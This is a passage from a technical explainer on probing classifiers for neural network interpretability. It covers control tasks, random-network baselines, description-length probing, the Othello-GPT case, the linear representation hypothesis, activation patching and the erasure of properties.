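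Control tasks are an imperfect test of memorisation because the control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe's memory. A random tag is a function of the word, and the activation vector contains information about the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports an example, using a method that prompts the model itself to do the labelling. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect memorisation, but doesn't prove it.

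Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* that it is also less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences, where there is no repeated word to attach a random label to. One solution is to identify a shortcut the probe might be using and randomise the labels in a way that keeps the shortcut useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which states from a model's written reasoning will correct a direct answer when the experimenter copies them in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves any advantage from knowing the position but removes any other link between states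 and labels. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Untrained networks and input-only baselines

Control tasks change the labels. Another approach is to keep the labels and randomise the network. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into a recurrent network with random weights, and a linear probe on its output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, only 0.3 points below ELMo's trained second layer. (Its selectivity was much lower, at 20.6.)

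An *input-only baseline* omits the network and gives a probe only the words, or vectors that don't depend on context. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared a trained network with both this baseline and a network with random weights. When the task was to name the grammatical relation between two words, their probe scored 80.9% with ELMo's context-free word vectors, 90.3% with vectors from random layers and 94.0% with vectors from the trained first layer. The trained layer improved on the baseline by 13.1 points, but random layers alone improved on it by 9.4. Random weights mix information from neighbouring words into each vector, and the probe can learn to use the mixture.

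The two baselines rule out different explanations. If a probe on the activations does no better than a probe on the words alone, the network may have contributed nothing. If it beats the words-only probe but not a probe on an untrained network with random weights, the improvement may come from the architecture rather than from training. The probe by He and colleagues for singular and plural subjects passed the words-only test, because a probe on the prompt's tokens scored near chance. This test also matters for probes meant to detect deception, because deceptive text may contain telltale words.

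An input-only baseline can also be too strong. A second large network trained on the raw text might match any probe, but only by repeating computation that the first network had already done. For a fair comparison, the baseline should be about as powerful as the probe.

Even a trained network can encode a property that doesn't help with its training task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes still learned to predict the property.

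### Description length

Accuracy doesn't measure how much work the probe had to do. Voita and Titov measure this by treating the probe as a way of compressing the labels. Suppose that Alice has a set of activation vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, a label to which it assigns probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is one bit at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.015 bits at $p = 0.99$. All $n$ labels together cost

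$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i).$$

But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message has to pay for that too. One method, the *online code*, divides the labels into batches that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. Alice sends the first batch without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. She and Bob each train an identical probe on that batch and use it to encode the next, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If $\theta_j$ is the probe trained on the first $t_j$ labels, the total is

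$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_j}(y_i \mid h_i).$$

A probe that picks up a general rule from few examples gives a short code. One that has to memorise words pays for every word it hasn't yet seen. Another method, the *variational code*, charges for the probe's weights directly. It treats them as random, with a distribution $\alpha$ before training and $\beta$ after, and adds the divergence between the two to the expected cost of the labels:

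$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[L(\theta)\big],$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the cost $L$ defined above for a probe with weights $\theta$. Weights whose exact values don't matter add little to the total.

Voita and Titov tried this on Hewitt and Liang's control task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. The variational method, which also removes unnecessary units, left hidden layers of 33 and 49 units for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones. They repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags for all ten.

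They then compared trained and random networks on several tasks. Each cell gives accuracy and the length of the online code in kilobits:

| Task | Context-free word vectors | Random first layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3%, 462 | 95.7%, 294 | 97.8%, 192 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9%, 1,149 | 77.6%, 1,081 | 86.4%, 570 |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9%, 175 | 90.3%, 106 | 94.0%, 74 |
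| Semantic role (who did what) | 81.1%, 381 | 84.4%, 365 | 91.9%, 212 |
| Whether two phrases corefer | 89.9%, 60 | 90.7%, 65 | 92.9%, 51 |

For parts of speech, training the layer improved accuracy by only two points but shortened the code by about a third. Code lengths depend on the number of examples and classes, so they are comparable only within a row. The online and variational codes mostly agreed, but for coreference in the second layer, the online code was shorter with the trained network (55 kilobits against 65) and the variational code was shorter with the random one (54 against 57).

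### Usable information

A definition from 2020 makes the dependence on the probe explicit. Xu and colleagues chose a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, and asked how much the best member of the family gains by seeing the state. The uncertainty that remains after it has seen the state is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid H) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[H](Y)\big].$$

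With $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ as the same quantity for predictors that receive no input, the *usable information* is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid H).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, it can be much less. In the toy network whose third number, $h_3$, is −5 for Spanish, 0 for English and 5 for French, suppose the three languages are equally common. Whether a text is English then has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Spanish and French lie symmetrically on either side of English, so the best linear probe gives $h_3$ a weight of zero and always outputs a probability of one third. The usable information is therefore 0 bits for linear probes, but it is the full 0.918 bits for probes that can square $h_3$ first.

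If the next layer computed $h_3^2$, the linearly usable information would rise from 0 to 0.918 bits, while the mutual information would stay the same. So computation can increase usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it can't increase mutual information. Alain and Bengio's falling probe errors measured this increase in usable information. Nobody knows the best member of the family, so researchers estimate $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid H)$ from the held-out loss of the best probe they trained. Unlike a description length, this quantity doesn't account for how hard it was to find that probe.

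### How powerful should a probe be?

More powerful probes are better for estimating mutual information. No probe can have an expected loss below the remaining uncertainty about the labels, $H(Y \mid H)$, so the entropy of the labels minus the probe's expected loss is a lower bound on $I(Y;H)$. The probe with the lowest expected loss gives the tightest bound. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues argued on these grounds in 2020 that researchers should use the most complex probe available.

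If the injectivity theorem holds, a perfect probe could read any property of the prompt from the last token's final vector, whether the network was trained or randomly initialized. Hewitt and Liang similarly point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information.

Pimentel and colleagues also proposed comparing the state $H$ with a degraded copy $c(H)$, for example one that keeps the word and discards its context. The quantity of interest is then the gain

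$$G = I(Z;H) - I(Z;c(H)),$$

where $Z$ is the property. They presented this as an improvement on control tasks, but Belinkov cites later work by Zhu and Rudzicz that found the two criteria almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments.

People who prefer simple probes want to know how accessible the information is, and a powerful probe can hide the difference between a property that is easy to read from the network and one that the probe had to compute. The usual objection to simple probes is that a network may store a property in a form that linear probes can't read. Hewitt and Liang found some support for this. Even with settings they had chosen for selectivity, their most accurate probe for grammatical dependencies had two hidden layers and scored 92.8%. A bilinear probe, which can only multiply pairs of entries from two vectors and add up the results, scored 91.0%. But the two-layer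 probe had lower selectivity (3.0 against 7.9), so they couldn't be sure where its extra accuracy came from.

Much of this disagreement is about which quantity to measure. A powerful probe is better for estimating what information is present, while a simple one is better for estimating what is easy to extract. In a second paper from 2020, Pimentel and colleagues recommended reporting accuracy across a range of probe complexities. That seems sensible, since a single score can't distinguish a property that a probe with ten units can extract from one that requires a thousand.

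Neuroscientists have a more specific reason to prefer linear readouts. A simple model neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a linear classifier can extract information from a region's activity, a single downstream neuron could too. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that some researchers call such information *explicit*. The argument carries over well to transformers, because each unit in a feed-forward block begins by computing a weighted sum of the rescaled residual stream, just as a linear probe does. The unit also receives the whole vector, while a neuron may receive input from only part of a region.

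Saying that a downstream unit *could* read something means only that some choice of weights would let it. The network's actual weights may ignore that direction entirely, as the output of the toy network ignored $h_3$. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also count some simple nonlinear readouts among the operations a neuron could perform, such as responding to how close a pattern is to a stored one. So the next stage isn't limited to using information that can be read linearly.

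The probe's weights also don't show where the information is. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give an example in which one measurement contains a signal plus noise, $h_1 = s + n$, and the other contains only the same noise, $h_2 = n$. The best linear readout of $s$ is $h_1 - h_2$, which gives both measurements equally large weights even though $h_2$ contains no information about the signal.

### The dead salmon test

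In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis of the scans. The analysis found locations that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a 2018 language model, after randomising all its weights. With 300 sentences from film reviews, several directions in the random activations correlated significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether a review was positive, and a probe did better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests removes such correlations. It doesn't help when a probe does far better than chance but no better than the same probe on a random network.

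The paper also collects similar findings about other methods. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced the output, can still look plausible after someone randomises the network's weights. Searches for circuits (small subnetworks that reproduce a behaviour) have produced explanations of random networks, and so has causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm. Sparse autoencoders have also found apparently meaningful features in random networks.

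The remedy that it proposes is a hypothesis test. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained network and records a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as probe accuracy, then repeats everything on $B$ randomised versions of the network to get scores $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The paper reports three such tests for linear probes:

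- On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than probes on 100 random versions. The scores of the later layers did show an upward trend relative to the random ones.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. Much of the information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.
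- To predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, the test used Pythia-160m and kept its trained embeddings while randomising the later blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and after the random blocks this fell to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

The film-review result may be partly due to a lack of data. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers and each probe was trained on only 900 sentences, so by Cover's count an unrestrained probe could have fitted almost any labelling. In the geography test, the improvement measures 25 standard deviations mostly because the random networks differ so little from one another. The paper describes the improvement as slight.

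Researchers can also use other null models, such as shuffled labels, partly trained networks or a random rotation of the activation vectors. Each addresses a different alternative explanation. A rotation tests claims about individual units but is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same score.

Beating a null model doesn't establish what the probe has found, either. The more serious problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same data equally well. If a dataset's French texts are all newspaper articles and its other texts are not, a detector of French and a detector of newspaper style will both score perfectly, and no p-value will distinguish them. Telling them apart requires testing on texts such as French novels and English newspapers.

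### The claim that remains

Suppose that a linear probe predicts whether a sentence's subject is plural from the activations at layer 20, at the last token before the verb. It succeeds on held-out sentences with new nouns. It also does clearly better than a similar probe on the words alone, than the same probe on randomised networks, and than probes trained on control labels. Then the researcher may say that *for this network, at this layer and position, and on inputs like these, training has made the labelled distinction more accessible to a linear readout than the input and the architecture alone would make it.*

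Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about linear structure is well-defined only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. Studies can use the same label for different features. Some of those in the survey define gender through pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another looks at gender bias in sentences about nurses. The dataset can matter as much as the definition. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

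## What does a failed probe show?

A probe can fail to find information that the network has and uses. If the probe for plural subjects had scored 50%, the network might still represent whether a subject is plural. The information may be in a form that the probe can't read, at another layer or token, or spread over several tokens. The researcher may also have trained the probe on too few examples, or chosen a label that doesn't match any variable in the network.

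When a probe fails to find a property of the prompt, the least likely explanation, given the injectivity theorem, is that the information is completely absent from the network's internal state. The failure is therefore evidence, often weak, about how accessible the information is.

### The exclusive-or example

Suppose a state consists of two numbers, each of which is 1 or −1. We label a state positive if the product of its numbers is positive, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are positive, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are negative. With the labels swapped, this is *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

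A linear probe computes $s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + b$. If we add its scores for the two positive states, the weights cancel:

$$s(1,1) + s(-1,-1) = 2b = s(1,-1) + s(-1,1).$$

To get all four states right, the probe's scores would have to sum to more than zero over the two positive states and less than zero over the two negative ones, but both sums equal $2b$. It can get at most three of the four right, for example with $s = h_1 + h_2 - 1$. By Cover's formula, with the bias counted as a third dimension, a linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 labellings of these points. The two it can't fit are this one and its reverse.

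Ordinary training doesn't even reach three out of four. If the four states are equally common, the average penalty is lowest when all the weights are zero, which makes the probe output $p = 0.5$ every time.

A probe with one hidden layer of two units gets all four right:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\, h_1 + h_2), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\, -h_1 - h_2), \qquad s = u_1 + u_2 - 1.$$

The sum $u_1 + u_2$ equals $|h_1 + h_2|$, which is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they don't, so the score is 1 or −1.

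This probe computed the property rather than finding it in the state. The state contains $h_1$ and $h_2$, but nothing in it corresponds to their product until the probe's hidden layer combines them. A feed-forward block in the network could build the same two units, and a linear probe one layer later would then succeed. The nonlinear probe shows that the property can be computed from the state in one simple step, but not whether the network performs that step.

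Such combinations are often readable in real networks for no obvious reason. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concerns linear probes that predict the XOR of two unrelated properties of a text. One participant suggests that a network computes each property slightly differently when the other is true, and that a small systematic difference is enough for a probe to predict the XOR. In the toy example, adding a third number equal to $0.1\,h_1h_2$ would let a linear probe score 100%.

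Another participant's probes scored above 90% on each of two properties but at most 75% on their XOR. Someone else in the discussion points out that a probe can reach about 75% just by computing "or", which differs from XOR in one case out of four. A score of 75% on an XOR label is therefore no evidence that the XOR itself is linearly readable.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known failed probe was of a network trained on the board game Othello, and the failure turned out to involve an exclusive or. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one line of opposing discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with vectors of 512 numbers on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves,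 without the rules or the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty, to find out whether a network trained on Othello games kept track of the board. At the best layer, linear probes misclassified 20.4% of tiles, only a little better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%, compared with 25.4% for the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

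The linear probes' errors were mostly about colour. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, so a probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time, close to the linear probes' error rates.

The solution came from looking at individual neurons. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a neuron that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 after odd-numbered moves, and to the same discs with their colours swapped after even-numbered moves. This suggested that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to that player and −1 otherwise, and let $t$ be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black exactly when $mt = 1$, which is the labelling from the four-point example.

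A linear probe trained only on odd moves, or only on even ones, was almost perfect, because $t$ is constant within each set. It also worked fairly well on the other moves after Nanda reversed its output. He suspects that the nonlinear probes had learned to compute the exclusive or of "I am playing white" and "this disc is mine". If so, those probes computed the colour from two variables that the network represented.

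Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then tested this systematically on the same network, with "mine", "yours" and "empty" as labels. The table gives error rates at the best and worst layers in each study:

| Study | Probe | Labels | Best layer | Worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 23.1% |
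| Li and colleagues | One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 11.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% | 37.8% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | 9.1% |

A linear probe did better with the new labels than the nonlinear probe did with the old ones. The new labels also suit the game. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that represents the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" needs to learn them only once. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers (2023)* reports similar linear codes in smaller models, including one with a single layer and a single attention head that learned to play legal moves about 95% of the time.

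Both groups also changed the network's activations to see whether its moves would change accordingly. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe gave one disc the opposite colour. Nanda and colleagues added a "mine" or "yours" direction. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position with unchanged activations, 0.12 with the first method and 0.10 with the second. So the intervention worked almost equally well with the less natural colour labels. During a given turn, changing a disc's colour also changes its owner, so we can't tell from this test whether the network represents colour or ownership.

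A label that seems natural to a person may not fit how a network represents information. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron that encodes the square of a distance. Someone probing for distance would call this encoding nonlinear, even though it is linear in squared distance.

Even with the right labels, the probes became less accurate late in the game, when the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network no longer needed the complete board at that stage or used another method because it had failed to compute the board.

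### Wrong layer, wrong token

A probe can also fail because it reads activations from the wrong place. In one experiment from the LessWrong discussion, each text ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". A probe for the word "true" did badly, probably because it read the last token, one position too late. Performance also depends on the layer. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which linear probes for properties such as hallucination, refusal and truthfulness worked best at layer 15.

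Sometimes there is no single right position to probe. Suppose a property depends on whether a text contains an even or odd number of negations. Before attention has combined them, each "not" may be easy to detect at its own position while no vector contains the total. Dokme and Heck found a related problem in dialogues, where probes at the last position often missed a value that was still easy to detect at the position where the user had mentioned it.

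A probe could read all the positions together, but with twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each, it would need 81,920 weights and many more training examples. It could instead read the average of the twenty vectors, which needs only 4,096 weights but shrinks a signal at one position to a twentieth of its size and discards the order of the tokens.

### Too few examples

Even a perfectly linear property can be hard to find among thousands of dimensions. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed about 100,000 training examples before they stopped improving, even though Othello-GPT's vectors have only 512 numbers.

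A simplified model shows how the number of examples matters. Suppose that two classes of activation vectors differ by a distance $\delta$ along one direction, and that each of the $d$ dimensions also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher averages $n$ examples from each class and uses the difference between the averages as the probe's weights. Each weight then contains noise with variance $2/n$, and this noise accumulates over all $d$ dimensions. If the threshold is halfway between the true class means, the probe's expected accuracy is approximately

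$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2d/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With unlimited examples, this approaches $\Phi(\delta/2)$. For $d = 4{,}096$ it gives:

| Examples per class | Strong signal ($\delta = 4$) | Weak signal ($\delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 51% |
| 100 | 79% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 57% |
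| 10,000 | 97% | 64% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 69% |

With 100 examples per class, the weak signal is almost undetectable, even though the best linear probe would be right 69% of the time. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the numbers for a real network will differ.

Small datasets can even push accuracy below 50%. In one case from the LessWrong discussion, the researcher trained probes on 80% of 3,000 statements about cities, using vectors of 5,120 numbers, and some scored well below chance on the remaining 20%. He suggests that the split caused this. If half of the statements about India are true, and the training set happens to contain more true ones than false, the test set must contain more false ones than true. A probe that has learned to associate "India" with truth will then score below chance on the test statements about India.

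### The linear representation hypothesis

How much a failed linear probe tells us depends on whether networks generally represent things linearly. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that they do. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate two parts of it. The first is that each feature (a variable the network represents) corresponds to a single direction. The second is that the state is a sum of a few active features out of a very large number:

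$$h(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on input $x$, which is zero for most features, and $v_i$ is the feature's direction. There can be far more features than dimensions if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers every feature, from a weak one, which covers only some. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover that feature. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one feature, model, layer and dataset. The feature then counts as linearly represented if at least one linear readout has an expected error below a chosen tolerance. A failed probe is only one linear readout, so it doesn't refute even this narrow claim unless the researcher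 can show that no other linear readout would have done much better.

Much evidence supports the weak version. Lee and colleagues list linear codes for sentiment, political leaning, the latitude and longitude of places, and the truth of statements, among many others. They also cite work by Merullo and colleagues (2025) on when linear codes appear. A linear map from a country's vector to its capital's worked well, but one from a company's to its CEO's did not, even though earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of fact well. Linear maps tended to work for pairs that often occur together in the training text. A model may therefore know a fact even when a linear readout fails to find it.

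The days of the week and the months of the year are known exceptions to the one-direction claim. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange them in order around circles. They call a feature with several dimensions *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A circle is irreducible because a position on one axis limits the possible positions on the other, and most points have nonzero values on both. Lee and colleagues' survey lists other exceptions, including spiral codes for numbers and, in a recurrent network, concentric codes for token position.

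A linear probe can read some properties from a circular code but not others. Suppose the days of the week lie in order around a circle. A linear probe restricted to the plane of the circle divides it with a straight line, which can separate any one day from the other six. No straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because a line divides a circle into only two arcs. The probe would therefore fail to detect whether a day is one of those three, although the day's position on the circle completely determines the answer.

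### Does the architecture force linear structure?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that transformers must represent many features linearly because their parts communicate through linear maps. These maps include the unembedding matrix and the part of each attention head that determines what the head copies from one position to another.

Let $W$ be one of these maps and $h(c)$ the state in context $c$. They call a feature $f$ *communicable* if it occurs in several contexts and some fixed weighted sum of the map's outputs, with weights $\phi$, gives its value in every context:

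$$\phi^{\top}W\,h(c) = g(f(c)),$$

where $g$ turns the feature's value into a number. With $w = W^{\top}\phi$, the left-hand side is just $w \cdot h(c)$. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, $c$ and $c'$, then $w \cdot (h(c) - h(c')) = 0$, so the two states can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. The part of the state that matters for this readout therefore lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context.

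The proof is sound for this readout, but the definition of "communicable" already assumes that a linear readout works in every context, so the theorem doesn't show that everything a network uses must be communicable in this sense. A feed-forward block can combine two weighted sums nonlinearly, as in the exclusive-or example. Attention also computes its weights by multiplying two vectors, and Saurez and colleagues say that their theorem may not hold for features involved in this step.

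In their own experiment, a linear probe failed on information that the network clearly used. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the unembedding matrix. The model was right about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same states was right only about 20% of the time (chance is about 1%). In some runs the number embeddings did form a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in those.

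If a model has an ordinary unembedding matrix, a linear probe at the final layer could match the model's accuracy by copying that matrix. The architecture therefore guarantees a linear readout of the answer just before the output, but not at an earlier layer, such as layer 10, or for a property that the model uses to reach its answer.

### Making a negative result informative

A negative result is informative to the extent that the experiment would have detected the property if it were there. First, the probe needs enough training data, which a researcher can check by plotting test accuracy against the number of training examples. If accuracy is still rising, the probe hasn't reached its limit. The test set also has to be large enough. With 100 test examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about five percentage points, so the result can't reliably distinguish a true accuracy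 of 57% from chance.

A more direct check is to plant a signal by adding a small vector $\alpha v$ to the activations of a random half of the examples, then train the same kind of probe to identify that half. The smallest $\alpha$ at which the probe reliably succeeds is the weakest signal the experiment can detect in the direction $v$. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so it is best to try several. If the probe recovers weak planted signals but still fails on the real property, the activations at that location probably do not contain a strong linear signal for it. Planting the product of two signals tests a nonlinear probe in the same way. Engels and colleagues did something similar when they tested their search for multi-dimensional features on artificial data containing known ones.

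A signal planted in the activations can't reveal that the researcher chose the wrong layer or token, but the model's own answers can help reveal it. Saurez and colleagues tried three readouts of Llama 3 8B's attention heads to identify the emotion in a sentence. Even with the best head, the readouts were right only 38% to 54% of the time. When the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, it chose the right emotion 68% of the time. The model therefore had information that the readouts missed, perhaps because each covered only one head. Researchers can also teach a model a particular fact, so that they know in advance what a readout should find.

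When testing whether a model uses a representation, a good control is an intervention of the same size that does have an effect. Engels and colleagues had reported that times of day shift the code for a weekday towards a neighbouring day, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's vector along the circle barely changed the predicted hour, but moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

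The second result makes the first much more convincing because it shows that the prompts and the measurement could detect a change in the represented time. Gupta and colleagues did find that times of day shifted the vectors along the circle, but by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They also looked for vectors between the days in prompts expressing uncertainty about the day and in 32,799 excerpts of web text, but neither filled the gaps. Time of day, the most plausible candidate, apparently does not fill them, though some other property might.

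## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A network can contain information that plays no part in its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one copy of each network on ordinary sentence pairs and another on the same number of pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help the second copy with the task. For one typical network design, probes identified the tense of new sentences with 82.9% accuracy in the first copy and 82.8% in the second, where guessing gives 50%. Results were similar when they probed for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

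Most of the information about tense came from the networks' word vectors, which had been trained earlier on another task. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy in the same design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Accuracy fell less for the probes for subject number (from 76.5% to 67.7%) and object number (from 72.3% to 63.9%).

The experiment has two weaknesses. An automatic parser selected the past-tense sentences, and its labels agreed with the probing labels only 89% of the time, so some of the selected sentences were probably in the present tense. Ravichander and colleagues also showed that training did not require tense, but they did not show that the trained network ignores it.

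### Rhymes at the end of a line

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes and interventions to study how language models write rhymes. They gave a model the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let it write the second, such as "and hoped that dawn would end the night." They wanted to know whether the model prepares the rhyme at the newline, before it starts the second line. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights.

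In the largest model of each family, a linear probe predicted the rhyming word much better from the newline's vector than from the vector at the next token. In Gemma-3, the biggest gap between the two positions grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. This could be a sign of planning, but it could also be that attention copies information about "fright" to the newline and no later computation uses it there.

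*Activation patching* can help decide between the two. The researcher runs the model on a prompt with a different rhyme, for example "fear" instead of "fright", and saves the vector at one layer and token. They then run the model on the original prompt, replace the corresponding vector with the saved one, and let the model continue. If the second line now tends to rhyme with "fear", something in that vector affects the choice of rhyme. The table shows how often the second line followed the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced a token's vectors at every layer.

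| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the information at the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in this model, the effect of patching the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, while the effect of patching the newline rose to 63% at layer 33. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word in late layers still changed the rhyme, even though the newline had already received the original rhyme. The newline's copy therefore had little influence in those models, although a probe could read it.

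As a control, Ma and Rui patched in either a vector of zeros or a vector from an unrelated sentence about the weather at the last word. This almost never produced the target rhyme, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. The main weakness is that they used only five pairs of prompts. At layer 33, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is 48% to 78%.

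They also tried *steering*, which adds a vector to the state instead of replacing it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ was the average vector for prompts with one rhyme minus the average for prompts with another, and the strength $\alpha$ was 1.5. Steering at the newline produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B and almost never in the other two large models. Computing the vectors required 1,000 prompts, but steering depends less on the peculiarities of any one prompt.

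### Erasing a property

Patching and steering change the value of a property, whereas erasure tries to remove the property altogether. The simplest method takes the weight vector $w$ of a trained probe and removes the part of the state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

This probe now gives every input the same score, but another probe may still find the property in the remaining directions. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore trains a new probe on the altered vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing.

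*LEACE* (2023) replaces the loop with a formula. For a yes-or-no property, let $\delta$ be the difference between the average vectors of the two classes, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, which we assume to be invertible. Then

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

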